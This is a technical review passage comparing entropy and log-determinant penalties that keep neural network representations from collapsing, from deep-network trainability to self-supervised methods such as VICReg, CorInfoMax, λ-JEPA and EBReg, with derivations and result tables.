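In Rutquist's first experiment, a simulated camera films a clock face at 28 by 28 pixels. The long hand turns once every 400 frames and the short hand once every 2,000, so the angle between them completes a cycle every 500 frames. The camera's position and rotation wander at random and the pixels are noisy. The pixels therefore change quickly while the angle changes slowly, as the smoothing penalty assumes.

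After training the nine-layer tanh network, Rutquist ran a new film through it. The activations in each layer fluctuated more slowly than those in the layer before, even though the network processes every frame separately. He then took 100 random frames, labelled them with the true cosine and sine of the angle, and fitted each as a weighted sum of the 16 outputs plus a constant. The root-mean-square error was about 0.2, which left about 8% of the variance unexplained. The same regression on the principal components of the pixels, or on averages of 4-by-4 blocks, gave estimates essentially uncorrelated with the truth, and more labels didn't help.

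These baselines show that the angle is not a linear function of the pixels, but they don't show that finding it requires this particular objective. Dropping the entropy term would be uninformative, since the smoothing penalty would then shrink all the weights to zero. A more useful comparison would be a network with random weights, or one with the log-determinant term only in the output layer. The second would test whether the hidden layers need the term.

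The second experiment used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Rutquist turned half of the training images into films in which the digit shifts, rotates, stretches and shears, and discarded their labels. He tested the network with nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each test image the label of the closest image in the other, labelled half of the training set. He measured the distance between images using the network's 16 outputs.

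The network's error rate was below 20% with 18 labelled images, the fewest that include every digit when images are taken in the dataset's order. This was about half the error rate for distances between raw pixels, block averages or principal components. The network stayed ahead up to 1,000 labels, but raw pixels and principal components did better with 10,000 or more.

A plausible explanation is that smoothing rewards the network for giving similar outputs to distorted versions of the same digit, which helps most when there are few examples to compare with. With thousands of labels, a test image usually has a close match among the raw images, and the detail that 16 outputs leave out starts to matter. The figure for 18 labels comes from a single set of 18 images, and another set could give a noticeably different result.

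Rutquist chose the layer sizes arbitrarily, compared no other settings, and stopped each run after about three hours for practical reasons. So the experiments show that a nine-layer network can learn something useful from smoothing and entropy together. They don't measure how much the log-determinant contributes or test whether it would matter more in a deeper network.

### Batch-entropy

Peer and colleagues needed an entropy estimate that gradient descent could increase. They plotted the activations of randomly chosen units, found them roughly Gaussian, and applied the Gaussian formula to each unit separately. The batch-entropy of a layer with $d$ units is the average

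$$H=\frac1{2d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_k^2+1\big)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of unit $k$ over the batch. The added 1 keeps $H$ from going below zero, and $H$ is zero only if every unit is constant. It has the same effect as adding a ridge of $1/(2\pi e)\approx0.059$ to every variance. Apart from this ridge and a constant, $H$ is the variance part of the log-determinant divided by $2d$.

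Batch-entropy leaves out the correlation part of the log-determinant, so a layer whose activations all lie on one line can score well. The rank-collapse example from earlier has the activation vectors (1,2,2), (2,4,4), (−1,−2,−2) and (3,6,6). Its three variances are 2.19, 8.75 and 8.75, which give a batch-entropy of 2.28 nats. Three uncorrelated units of variance 1 get only 1.45 nats, although their log-determinant is 0 and the collapsed layer's is minus infinity.

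Bozkurt, Gorguner and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Networks for Source Separation via Local Plasticity and Dendritic Computation*, give an approximation that shows what the missing part does. When correlations are weak,

$$\log\det(\Sigma+\varepsilon I)\approx\sum_i\log(\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon)-\frac12\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{\Sigma_{ij}^2}{(\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon)(\sigma_j^2+\varepsilon)}$$

Batch-entropy corresponds to the first sum. The second sum penalises every pair of correlated units. For two units of variance 1 and a negligible $\varepsilon$, it lowers the result by 0.01 at correlation 0.1, almost exactly the true reduction. At correlation 0.9 it lowers the result by 0.81, about half the true reduction of 1.66. That work uses the approximation to separate mixed signals and doesn't test deep networks.

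### Why a constant layer stops learning

Peer and colleagues argue that a classifier cannot learn if any layer has zero batch-entropy. If one layer is constant across the batch, so is every later layer, because each computes its activations from the one before. Let $a$ be the last hidden layer's activation vector, $g$ the vector of predicted class probabilities, and $y$ the label, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient for the output weights is $(g-y)a^{\top}$ for one image. If $a$ and $g$ are the same for every image, the average over a batch is

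$$(g-\bar y)\,a^{\top}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average label. In a batch with equal numbers of all ten digits, every entry of $\bar y$ is 0.1, so the gradient contains nothing about which image has which label. Training moves every predicted probability to 0.1 and then stops.

In a deep ReLU network with random weights, rank collapse gives inputs of similar length nearly the same activation vector, so each unit's variance falls towards zero. Peer and colleagues measured a batch-entropy slightly above zero at the output of an untrained 15-layer network. In a 30-layer network it was zero and stayed there during training. A term that depends only on variances can detect this kind of collapse.

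### From maximisation to targets

Peer and colleagues first tried to maximise batch-entropy while minimising the classification loss. They report that the resulting networks had low accuracy, but give no figures. They attribute this to batch-entropy having no upper limit, which means training can keep raising it instead of reducing the classification loss. The log-determinant has the same problem in ReLU networks.

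They therefore gave each layer a target. With $E$ for the classification loss and $m$ for the number of layers, the total loss is

$$E\cdot\Big(1+\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}\big(H_l-\max(\alpha_{\min},|\alpha_l|)\big)^2\Big)$$

Each layer's target $\alpha_l$ changes during training along with the weights, and $\beta$ and the starting value of $\alpha_l$ are chosen by a search over several settings. The entropy term is multiplied by $E$, so it shrinks as the classifier improves.

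Each target can move towards the entropy its layer already has, so only the minimum $\alpha_{\min}$ is a firm constraint. Peer and colleagues suggest a value such as 0.2 for it. If all units in a layer have the same variance, a batch-entropy of 0.2 requires a standard deviation of only 0.17. In practice the constraint is close to the entropy floor that Rutquist planned, except that the squared penalty also lowers a layer's entropy when it is above its target.

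### Very deep networks

For their main comparison, Peer and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with 1,000 units per layer on MNIST for 100 epochs. Each figure is the mean test accuracy over five runs.

| Hidden layers | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.94% | 98.95% |
| 20 | 97.86% | 98.48% |
| 30 | 11.35% | 92.84% |
| 40 | 11.35% | 93.51% |
| 50 | 11.35% | 92.93% |

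A network that answers "1" for every test image gets 11.35% accuracy. The entropy term had no effect at 10 layers, where the network already trained well without it, but at 30 layers the network learned only with the term.

The weight $\beta$ that produced these results was between 0.0001 and 0.001. Such a small value may have been enough because the experiments used Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its gradient. Even a very small gradient can therefore move the parameters at normal speed if there is no larger one, and in a collapsed network the gradient of the classification loss is close to zero.

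With the same term, a fully connected network of 500 layers reached 95.2% accuracy on MNIST, and a convolutional one with no pooling, normalisation or skip connections reached 99.2%. In both networks the entropy part of the loss rose during training. Peer and colleagues conclude that the term has to stay active throughout training.

They also trained the 500-layer fully connected network with four normalisation methods in place of the term. Batch normalisation reached 11.74%, and layer normalisation, weight normalisation and self-normalising units all stayed at 11.35%. The batch normalisation figure fits the earlier result that its gradients grow exponentially with depth even though the rank stays high. The 95.2% is less reliable than the figures in the table because it is the best of several runs, chosen by test accuracy.

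The extra depth did not improve accuracy, however. The network with 10 layers and no entropy term had an error rate of about 1%, while the networks with 30 to 500 layers had error rates between 5% and 7%. The term also improved deep autoencoders, but a shallow one still did better. Peer and colleagues scored the autoencoders by structural similarity between the original and the rebuilt image, where 1 means identical. On MNIST, an autoencoder with five hidden layers in each half scored 0.12 without the term and 0.65 with it. Without the term, it produced the average image whatever its input was. With 25 layers in each half, the scores were 0.12 and 0.39. With a single hidden layer in each half, the score was 0.75 either way.

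### Residual networks and transformers

Residual networks are a harder test of whether more entropy helps, because their skip connections already keep them trainable. Peer and colleagues trained convolutional versions with 26, 74 and 152 layers on five image datasets. Regularising the output of a residual block had no effect, so they applied the regularisation term to the layers inside the blocks. Accuracy was higher with the term in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

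Most of the gains are small. The largest, at 152 layers, were from 62.47% to 64.68% on CIFAR-100 and from 50.33% to 52.45% on a reduced version of ImageNet with 100 classes. In both cases the runs without the term varied widely, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.9 points. Only three of the 13 gains exceed twice their standard error. If the term did nothing, at least 13 wins out of 15 would occur about 0.4% of the time, but the networks with the term also benefited from an extra search over $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

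The evidence for transformers is weaker. Peer and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a pretrained language model, on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and judging grammar. The term raised the score in five of six comparisons, but every gain was smaller than its standard error.

The best targets differed between the two kinds of network. Residual networks did best with $\alpha$ around 1, and their best value tended to rise with dataset difficulty, from 0.5 on MNIST to 1.5 on CIFAR-100. BERT did best at about 0.3. The largest targets did not always perform best, so more entropy was not always better.

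### Training on correlative information

Bozkurt and colleagues wanted a training method that a brain could plausibly use. Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same weights that carry activations forwards, and nobody has found such shared connections between neurons. Their objective is the sum of the correlative mutual information (defined earlier) between successive layers, minus a multiple of the squared error at the output.

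The resulting network doesn't compute its activations in a single forward pass. For each input, the activations start from some value and follow the gradient of the objective until they settle. Three influences act on a layer with activation vector $r$:

- a push from the log-determinant that spreads the layer's activations over all directions, along $(R+\epsilon I)^{-1}r$, where $R$ is the layer's matrix of second moments;
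- a pull towards the linear prediction from the layer below;
- a pull towards the linear prediction from the layer above, which has its own set of weights.

Connections between units of the same layer store the inverse matrix. The network settles twice for each training input, once freely and once with its output nudged towards the correct label, and the weights change according to the difference between the two settled states. This rule, called equilibrium propagation, was already in use for other networks.

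Bozkurt and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer, which had 500 units for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The table gives mean test accuracies over ten runs. All the methods in the table use squared error at the output. Feedback alignment is backpropagation with fixed random weights on the backward path.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlative information | 97.62% | 88.14% | 51.86% |
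| Ordinary equilibrium propagation | 97.61% | 88.06% | 49.28% |
| Feedback alignment | 97.99% | 88.72% | 50.75% |
| Backpropagation | 97.58% | 88.39% | 52.75% |

The closest comparison is with ordinary equilibrium propagation, which uses the same two phases. The new networks did 2.6 points better on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.1 points better on the other two datasets. They differ from the ordinary ones in the entropy term, the prediction errors, the separate backward weights and the connections within layers, so we can't attribute the 2.6 points to any one of these. The networks also had only one hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't test whether the objective keeps information flowing through many layers.

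### Error Broadcast and Decorrelation

Among all functions of the input $x$, the one with the lowest mean squared error is the average of the correct output $y$ over all cases with that $x$. Its error is uncorrelated with every function of $x$, since otherwise one could use the correlation to improve the prediction. Hidden activations are functions of $x$, so a well-trained network's output error should be uncorrelated with them. Erdogan and colleagues use this property to define a loss for each layer, the sum of the squared correlations between its activations and the output error.

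Their method, Error Broadcast and Decorrelation (EBD), sends the output error directly to every layer. On the way, a matrix multiplies it, namely the running estimate of the correlations between that layer's activations and the error. If the matrix is random and never changes, EBD becomes an older method called direct feedback alignment. The log-determinant term that EBD adds to each layer is the layer entropy

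$$\frac12\log\det(R+\varepsilon I)$$

where $R$ is the layer's running matrix of second moments.

Erdogan and colleagues also added the entropy term to direct feedback alignment and kept the rest of the method, which gives a comparison with and without it. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Network | Direct feedback alignment | The same with the entropy term | EBD | Backpropagation |
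|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 52.1% | 52.2% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Convolutional | 58.4% | 58.6% | 66.4% | 75.2% |
| Locally connected | 62.2% | 62.1% | 64.3% | 67.8% |

A locally connected network resembles a convolutional one but uses different weights at each position in the image. The differences between the first two columns are all within the variation between runs, and on MNIST they are at most 0.1 points. Only the fully connected row tests the log-determinant of activations by itself, because the convolutional and locally connected layers use the log-determinant of a matrix built from their weights.

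The settings may have weakened the term. For the fully connected networks, Erdogan and colleagues list a forgetting factor of 0.99999 for $R$ and a batch size of 20, so the running average reaches back about 100,000 batches, or 40 of the run's 120 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. The term pushes hardest along the directions that had little variance over that period, which may not be the directions with little variance now.

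The entropy term's effect on training time was clearer than its benefit. On CIFAR-10, direct feedback alignment took 2.85 times as long as backpropagation in the fully connected network, and 6.94 times as long with the entropy term. Much of this increase comes from the small batches. Factorising the matrix of a 1,024-unit layer takes about 180 million multiplications, while passing 20 images through that layer takes about 63 million. Erdogan and colleagues also recalculated the inverse matrix at every step in these networks, and expect updating it from batch to batch to be much faster. In the convolutional network, the entropy term raised the time from 2.10 to 3.24 times that of backpropagation.

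EBD beat direct feedback alignment by 2 to 8 points on CIFAR-10. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy term, because every EBD network included it. The EBD networks also had penalties that favour sparse activations, and the other networks did not. Erdogan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the matrices that carry the error, which adapt during training instead of staying random.

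They also replaced equilibrium propagation with EBD in the correlative-information networks. This raised accuracy from 51.0% to 55.7% on CIFAR-10 but barely changed it on MNIST. Both versions contain the log-determinant, so the gain comes from the learning rule. When they trained on one image at a time, a ten-layer version reached 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and 96.4% on MNIST, compared with 53.4% and 94.9% for a three-layer version. A ten-layer network can therefore learn with the log-determinant, but there is no ten-layer network without it for comparison.

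### Depth and the missing comparison

The null result for direct feedback alignment is compatible with the large effects that Peer and colleagues found. Their entropy term also had no effect at 10 layers, and began to matter where activations stopped differing between inputs. The fully connected network that Erdogan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has three hidden layers and reached 52.1% accuracy without an entropy term, so there was probably no such collapse for the term to prevent.

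A more informative experiment would compare three versions of a 30-layer ReLU network: one without any entropy term, one with batch-entropy, and one with the full log-determinant under a limit on the variances. Batch-entropy alone makes such a network trainable, but it gives the same value to 1,000 independent units as to 1,000 copies of one unit. Any difference between the last two versions would therefore measure the effect of the log-determinant's penalty on correlations. The log-determinant could improve on batch-entropy, with which the 30-layer network reached only 92.84%, compared with 98.94% for the 10-layer one, although correlated units are only one possible reason for that gap.

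## How the log-determinant compares with other penalties against collapse

Batch-entropy does not account for correlations. Other penalties act on them directly, usually by squaring them, which approximates the log-determinant when correlations are weak. The series expansion behind this approximation shows where the two differ.

### Squared correlations

Write a layer's correlation matrix as $I+E$, where $E$ contains the correlations and has zeros on its diagonal. If the eigenvalues $e_1,\dots,e_d$ of $E$ all lie strictly between −1 and 1, the series for the logarithm gives

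$$-\log\det(I+E)=-\sum_i\log(1+e_i)=-\sum_i e_i+\frac12\sum_i e_i^2-\frac13\sum_i e_i^3+\dots$$

The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal of $E$, which is 0. Their squares add up to the sum of all squared entries of $E$, where every pair of units appears twice. So for small $E$

$$-\log\det(I+E)\approx\frac12\sum_{i\ne j}\rho_{ij}^2=\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}^2$$

Here are both sides for some layers whose units all have variance 1:

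| Layer | $-\log\det$ | Sum of squared correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, correlation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two units, correlation 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Two units, correlation 0.99 | 3.92 | 0.98 |
| Two identical units | ∞ | 1 |
| Three units, every correlation 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Three units, every correlation −0.5 | ∞ | 0.75 |
| 100 units, every correlation 0.1 | 8.0 | 49.5 |

Two identical units add only 1 to the squared penalty, so training can keep a duplicate if that lowers the rest of the loss by more than the penalty. The gradients differ even more than the values. At correlation 0.99, the gradient with respect to correlation has magnitude 99.5 for the log-determinant and 1.98 for the squared penalty.

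Squaring also discards the signs of the correlations. Three units whose correlations are all −0.5, the redundant case from earlier, get the same squared penalty as three units whose correlations are all 0.5. The squared penalty can also be too large. In the last row of the table, which has 100 weakly correlated units, the largest eigenvalue of $E$ is 9.9, so the series no longer converges, and the squared penalty is six times too large.

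Cogswell and colleagues' DeCov penalty is the sum of the squared covariances of all pairs of units. A network can lower it by shrinking its activations, because covariances, unlike correlations, depend on scale. Setting all weights to zero minimizes the penalty, so DeCov can't prevent collapse by itself.

The gradients show what is missing. If $\Sigma=I+E$ and $E$ is small, then $\Sigma^{-1}\approx I-E$, and the log-determinant pushes a vector with deviation $\delta$ from the mean by

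$$\frac2n\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta\approx\frac2n\,\delta-\frac2n\,E\delta$$

The part with $E\delta$ is exactly the push that DeCov applies. The other part moves every vector away from the mean, which DeCov does not do.

DeCov was meant to reduce overfitting in supervised networks. In one experiment, Cogswell and colleagues trained a classifier on images of two handwritten digits side by side. In the training images, a left digit of 4 or lower always came with a right digit of 5 or higher, while in the test images the two digits were unrelated. Test accuracy for the right digit was 96.75% without a regulariser, 97.39% with dropout (switching off random units during training) and 97.99% with DeCov. Decorrelation can therefore help a network that has not collapsed, but the experiment didn't include a log-determinant penalty.

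The self-supervised learning methods Barlow Twins and VICReg combine squared correlations or covariances with a term that maintains the variances. Both compare the network's outputs for two altered versions, or views, of each image. Barlow Twins computes the correlation between each unit's output for one view and every unit's output for the other, and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity. This rules out a constant output, because a constant unit can't reach the correlation of 1 required on the diagonal. VICReg penalizes squared covariances and adds a penalty of $1-s$ for each unit whose standard deviation $s$ is below 1. As $s$ shrinks, VICReg's push to increase it stays roughly constant, whereas the log-determinant's push grows as $1/s$ until the ridge limits it.

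Squared covariances also depend on how the units are aligned with the principal axes. Two uncorrelated units with variances 1.5 and 0.5 have a DeCov penalty of 0. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives both units variance 1 and covariance 0.5, which raises the penalty to 0.25, but the determinant stays at 0.75.

With a ridge of 0.0001, two identical units of variance 1 cost 8.5 under the log-determinant instead of infinity.

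### Whitening and coding rate reduction

Whitening imposes the isotropic optimum directly, so there is no penalty weight to choose. It subtracts the mean from the activations and multiplies them by $L^{-1}$, where $L$ is the Cholesky factor of $\Sigma$. The result has covariance $L^{-1}\Sigma L^{-\top}=I$.

The guarantee holds only for the whitened output. Suppose the layer before whitening has two uncorrelated units with variances 1 and 0.0001. Whitening multiplies the weak unit's activations, including their noise, by 100, so any loss computed afterwards has the same value as if both variances had been 1. In general, applying an invertible linear map to the activations only rotates the whitened vectors, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. A loss that depends only on those distances therefore does not push the activations before whitening to spread out. Whitening also fails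 if $\Sigma$ is singular, as it is for small batches.

Maximal coding rate reduction uses the log-determinant twice. If $R$ is the coding rate from earlier, $C$ the matrix of second moments for all inputs and $C_j$ the same matrix for the $n_j$ inputs of class $j$, the method maximises

$$R(C)-\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}\,R(C_j)$$

Maximizing the rate reduction, which is the rate of the whole dataset minus the average rate of its classes, spreads out the dataset while keeping each class compact. Suppose a layer has two units, a noise variance $\varepsilon^2/d$ of 0.1, and two classes of equal size. If class 1 lies along the axis of one unit and class 2 along the axis of the other, each with a mean square of 2, then $C$ is the identity and $R(C)=\frac12\log(11^2)\approx2.40$ nats. Each class has a rate of $\frac12\log21\approx1.52$, so the reduction is 0.88. If both classes instead fill the plane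 evenly, the log-determinant of the whole layer, $R(C)$, is still 2.40, but the reduction is 0.

This addresses the objection that the log-determinant rewards irrelevant variation. If lighting varies equally within every class and independently of everything else, its contribution cancels. However, the method needs labels or some other grouping of the inputs. It also uses uncentred matrices, so two classes concentrated at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ have a reduction of 0, even though the sign of the first unit separates them.

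### Keeping two views alike without collapse

Self-supervised learning often trains a network to give similar outputs for two views of the same image, made by random cropping and colour changes. The network should then respond to what the views share, such as the object in the picture. However, the network can also make the outputs agree perfectly by giving the same output for every image, which is called collapse. Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization*, trained a ResNet-50 only to make the two outputs agree, and it collapsed.

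Methods differ mainly in how they prevent this. SimCLR pushes apart the outputs for different images, while BYOL and DINO train the network to match a slowly updated copy of itself. CorInfoMax uses the log-determinant. Ozsoy, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning with an Information Maximization Criterion*, start from the correlative mutual information between the outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the two views. It subtracts the log-determinant of the error in predicting one output from the other, and they simplify that error term in two steps:

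1. They replace $\log\det(R_e+\varepsilon I)$, where $R_e$ is the covariance matrix of the prediction error, with the first-order approximation $d\log\varepsilon+\frac1\varepsilon\mathrm{tr}\,R_e$.
2. They fix the prediction of $z_1$ to be $z_2$ itself, because the two outputs should be equal and not merely linearly related.

The result, up to constants, is to maximise

$$\log\det(\Sigma_1+\varepsilon I)+\log\det(\Sigma_2+\varepsilon I)-\frac2\varepsilon\,E\|z_1-z_2\|^2$$

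The approximation is accurate only if the prediction errors have variances well below $\varepsilon$, which Ozsoy and colleagues set to $10^{-8}$. They also choose the weight of the agreement term freely. For a batch of 512 images, the formula implies a weight of about 390,000 on the summed squared distances, but they used 250 for CIFAR-10. Their objective is therefore a log-determinant reward plus an agreement penalty, and it no longer estimates information. They normalise every output vector to length 1 to limit the scale, which keeps the total variance at or below 1.

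The usual way to judge such a network is to freeze it and train a linear classifier on its features. These are the accuracies in percent, with ResNet-50 for ImageNet and ResNet-18 for the other datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorInfoMax | 93.18 | 71.61 | 80.48 | 69.08 |
| VICReg | 92.07 | 68.54 | 79.40 | 68.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 92.10 | 70.90 | 80.38 | 68.7 |
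| Whitening | 91.55 | 66.10 | 69.06 | – |
| BYOL | 92.58 | 70.46 | 80.32 | 69.3 |

Only the first row comes from Ozsoy and colleagues' own runs. They copied the others from earlier papers and consider differences below about half a point insignificant. CorInfoMax clearly outperforms VICReg on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, whitening has no result and the other methods score close together.

The CorInfoMax paper makes one direct comparison with VICReg, pre-training its own VICReg network for the same 100 epochs on ImageNet and then fine-tuning both networks with few labels. CorInfoMax reached 44.89% accuracy with 1% of the labels and 64.36% with 10%, compared with 44.75% and 62.16% for VICReg. The log-determinant added almost no training time because it acts on a single layer of at most 512 outputs in a much larger network.

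### The layer that receives the penalty

All these methods apply the penalty to the output of a projection head, a small network between the backbone (the main network) and the loss. After training, people discard the head and use the backbone's output. Demirel and colleagues found that a penalty after the head can leave the backbone with a low rank.

Their example is LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025. It compares the head's outputs with a standard Gaussian distribution. After training on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the 512-unit backbone output had a rank score of 0.07, or about 36 directions. Demirel and colleagues measure rank with RankMe, a version of the effective rank that uses singular values instead of eigenvalues, so it gives somewhat higher counts. The output vectors of two different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.58.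 A nonlinear head can turn a low-rank input into a high-rank output, as in the earlier map from $(X,0)$ to $(X,|X|)$, so the loss after the head can be low while the backbone output stays low-rank.

#### Why a penalty on the hidden layer works in a linear network

Demirel and colleagues derive their penalty from a network with two linear layers, $h=W_1x$ and $\hat y=W_2h$. The quantity that matters is the imbalance

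$$\Delta=W_2^{\top}W_2-W_1W_1^{\top}$$

Under gradient descent with very small steps, the task loss changes both products by the same amount, so $\Delta$ stays at its initial value. Now add weight decay of strength $\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}$ on both layers and the term $-\frac\gamma2\log\det(W_1W_1^{\top})$. Weight decay shrinks $\Delta$ towards zero, and the log-determinant makes $W_1W_1^{\top}$ grow equally in every direction. Up to a constant that sets the speed of training, the imbalance then follows

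$$\dot\Delta=-2\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}\,\Delta-2\gamma I$$

It therefore converges to $-(\gamma/\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}})\,I$ whatever the task. At that point

$$W_1W_1^{\top}=W_2^{\top}W_2+\frac{\gamma}{\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}}\,I$$

so no eigenvalue of $W_1W_1^{\top}$ is below $\gamma/\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}$. If the inputs vary in every direction, so do the hidden activations. The result requires at least as many inputs as hidden units. In a test with eight units per layer, $\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.2$, the predicted imbalance was −2 in every direction, and the measured values lay between −2.005 and −1.984.

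This exact balance doesn't hold in nonlinear networks, where Demirel and colleagues penalise the covariance matrix itself. Their penalty, SACReg, is the trace and log-determinant loss from earlier with equal weights on the two terms, plus half the squared length of the mean vector. Their method, λ-JEPA, applies this penalty to the backbone and the head, and adds a term that makes the views agree.

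They compute $\Sigma$ from the average output over all views of an image. If the variation between images has covariance $B$ and the variation between views of one image has covariance $A$, single-view outputs have covariance $B+A$, but averages over six independent views have covariance $B+A/6$. Exaggerating the differences between crops of the same image therefore increases the log-determinant only a little. Rutquist's smoothing penalty serves the same purpose for films.

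#### Accuracy against LeJEPA and VISReg

Demirel and colleagues trained two sizes of vision transformer, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet and, under "transfer", the average accuracy of linear classifiers on eight other image datasets. VISReg (2026) combines a variance penalty with a test of the distribution's shape. Like DINO, iBOT trains the network to match a slowly updated copy of itself.

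| Method | ViT-S, ImageNet | ViT-S, transfer | ViT-B, ImageNet | ViT-B, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ-JEPA | 69.7% | 77.6% | 74.2% | 80.9% |
| LeJEPA | 62.5% | 68.7% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| VISReg | – | – | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| DINO | 70.0% | 75.7% | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| iBOT | 70.9% | 75.9% | 77.0% | 80.7% |

After 400 epochs, the ViT-B version reached 76.0% on ImageNet and 82.0% on transfer, higher than VISReg (74.6% and 79.1%) but lower than iBOT (78.5% and 83.2%).

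λ-JEPA differs from LeJEPA and VISReg in its head penalty, choice of views and loss weights as well as its backbone penalty, so its 4.5-point gain over LeJEPA on ViT-B doesn't measure the effect of the log-determinant alone. The LeJEPA models also came from another group, whose documentation lists more training images than the standard ImageNet set contains.

A second set of experiments is much closer to a clean test. Demirel and colleagues trained six existing methods (LeJEPA, VICReg, VISReg, SimCLR, DINO and BYOL) on ImageNet-100 with and without SACReg on the backbone, kept everything else the same, and averaged the results over three runs. With SACReg, the backbone's rank and the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification rose substantially for all six methods. Linear classifiers also improved, though only slightly for VICReg. DINO needed a different SACReg weight because the standard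 rule for setting it lowered DINO's accuracy.

The improvement came because the classes became easier to separate using the average output of each image. This outweighed an increase in how sensitive the directions that predict the classes were to the choice of view. The views of an image generally became less similar, so the improvement did not come from making them more alike.

The test adds the penalties on the mean, the trace and the log-determinant all at once, so it doesn't say which of them matters. It also raises the question whether any penalty on the backbone would do. Demirel and colleagues checked this by adding LeJEPA's own Gaussian test to the backbone and leaving its original losses in place:

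| Measure at the backbone | LeJEPA | With its test also on the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of different images | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Rank as a share of 512 units | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Linear classifier | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 52.4% | 48.1% |

The Gaussian test removed the shared component of the vectors but hardly changed the rank, and accuracy fell. Both the layer and the kind of penalty therefore matter. The penalty should act directly on the activations that will be used later, because a nonlinear layer between them and the penalty can create the required spread by itself. An objective that covers every layer, like Rutquist's, includes those activations automatically, though it may also constrain layers that should discard information.

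The results on video are mixed. Demirel and colleagues replaced the loss of LeVJEPA, the video version of LeJEPA, and kept the rest of its training pipeline. After 1,085 epochs, accuracy on a dataset that requires following movement over time was 48.3%, against 40.4% for LeVJEPA. Accuracy on single images from ImageNet was 57.1%, against 61.0% for LeVJEPA.

### Tests of the whole distribution

LeJEPA's test is meant to detect the rings and crosses that the log-determinant misses. It projects the outputs onto random directions and measures how far the results on each one are from a standard normal distribution. If the projections onto every direction are exactly standard normal, the whole distribution must be a standard Gaussian. In the X-shaped distribution from earlier, for example, the sum of the two units is 0 for half of all inputs, so the projection at 45 degrees is not normal.

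Testing single random directions can miss collapse because the variance along each one averages over the spectrum. Suppose a layer of 512 units has a total variance of 512, spread evenly over 46 directions. The variance along a random direction is then 1 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.2. Most projections look close to the target, although 466 directions are empty and the log-determinant is minus infinity. This may explain why the rank changed little when Demirel and colleagues moved the test to the backbone. Their own penalty also uses random projections, but onto 128 dimensions at a time. For this layer, at least 82 directions in each 128-dimensional projection would have no variance.

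Kappiyath and colleagues try to maximise the entropy of the outputs directly, without assuming that they are Gaussian. Their method, EBReg, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the outputs, which gives them a density even if they lie on a lower-dimensional surface. A small second network learns to predict the noise from the noisy output. This prediction gives the score, the gradient of the log-density, which points towards regions where outputs are more crowded. Training alternates between 16 updates of the second network and one update of the main network, which moves the outputs against the score while keeping the outputs for the two views similar. A normalisation step limits the scale of the outputs.

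For Gaussian outputs, the entropy that EBReg maximises is a constant plus

$$\frac12\log\det(\Sigma+\sigma^2I)$$

which is the log-determinant with a ridge of $\sigma^2$. It therefore has the same difficulty with directions that have already collapsed. Kappiyath and colleagues prove this for outputs of any distribution. In a direction without variance, the noisy output consists of noise alone, so each example gets a random push and the pushes average to zero. Exact collapse is a stationary point. If the direction has a little Gaussian variance, independent of the other directions, the expected push increases that variance by a fixed fraction per step. The analysis assumes an exact score and covers only this one term of the loss, so it doesn't guarantee that a collapsed network recovers.

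The noise is also strong. In the ResNet-50 experiments $\sigma$ was 4.5, which is equivalent to a ridge of about 20. If normalisation gives every output a variance of 1, the relative push on a nearly constant direction is only about 5% stronger than on a direction with variance 1. With the ridge of 0.0001 in λ-JEPA it is up to 10,000 times as strong. If $\sigma^2$ is much larger than every eigenvalue, then

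$$\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{\Sigma}{\sigma^2}\Big)\approx\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{4\sigma^4}\sum_{i,j}\Sigma_{ij}^2$$

With fixed variances, only the squared covariances can change. In this limit, then, maximising the entropy amounts to decorrelating the units, as DeCov does. This may be part of the reason why EBReg and VICReg performed almost equally in the same setup:

| Backbone | Penalty | Linear classifier on ImageNet | Effective rank of backbone |
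|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | VICReg | 68.02% | 1,368 |
| ResNet-50 | LeJEPA's test | 66.42% | 1,256 |
| ResNet-50 | EBReg | 67.92% | 1,431 |
| ViT-L | LeJEPA's test | 75.32% | 648 |
| ViT-L | EBReg | 75.57% | 759 |
| ViT-H | I-JEPA with StoP | 79.33% | 527 |
| ViT-H | The same plus EBReg | 79.41% | 957 |

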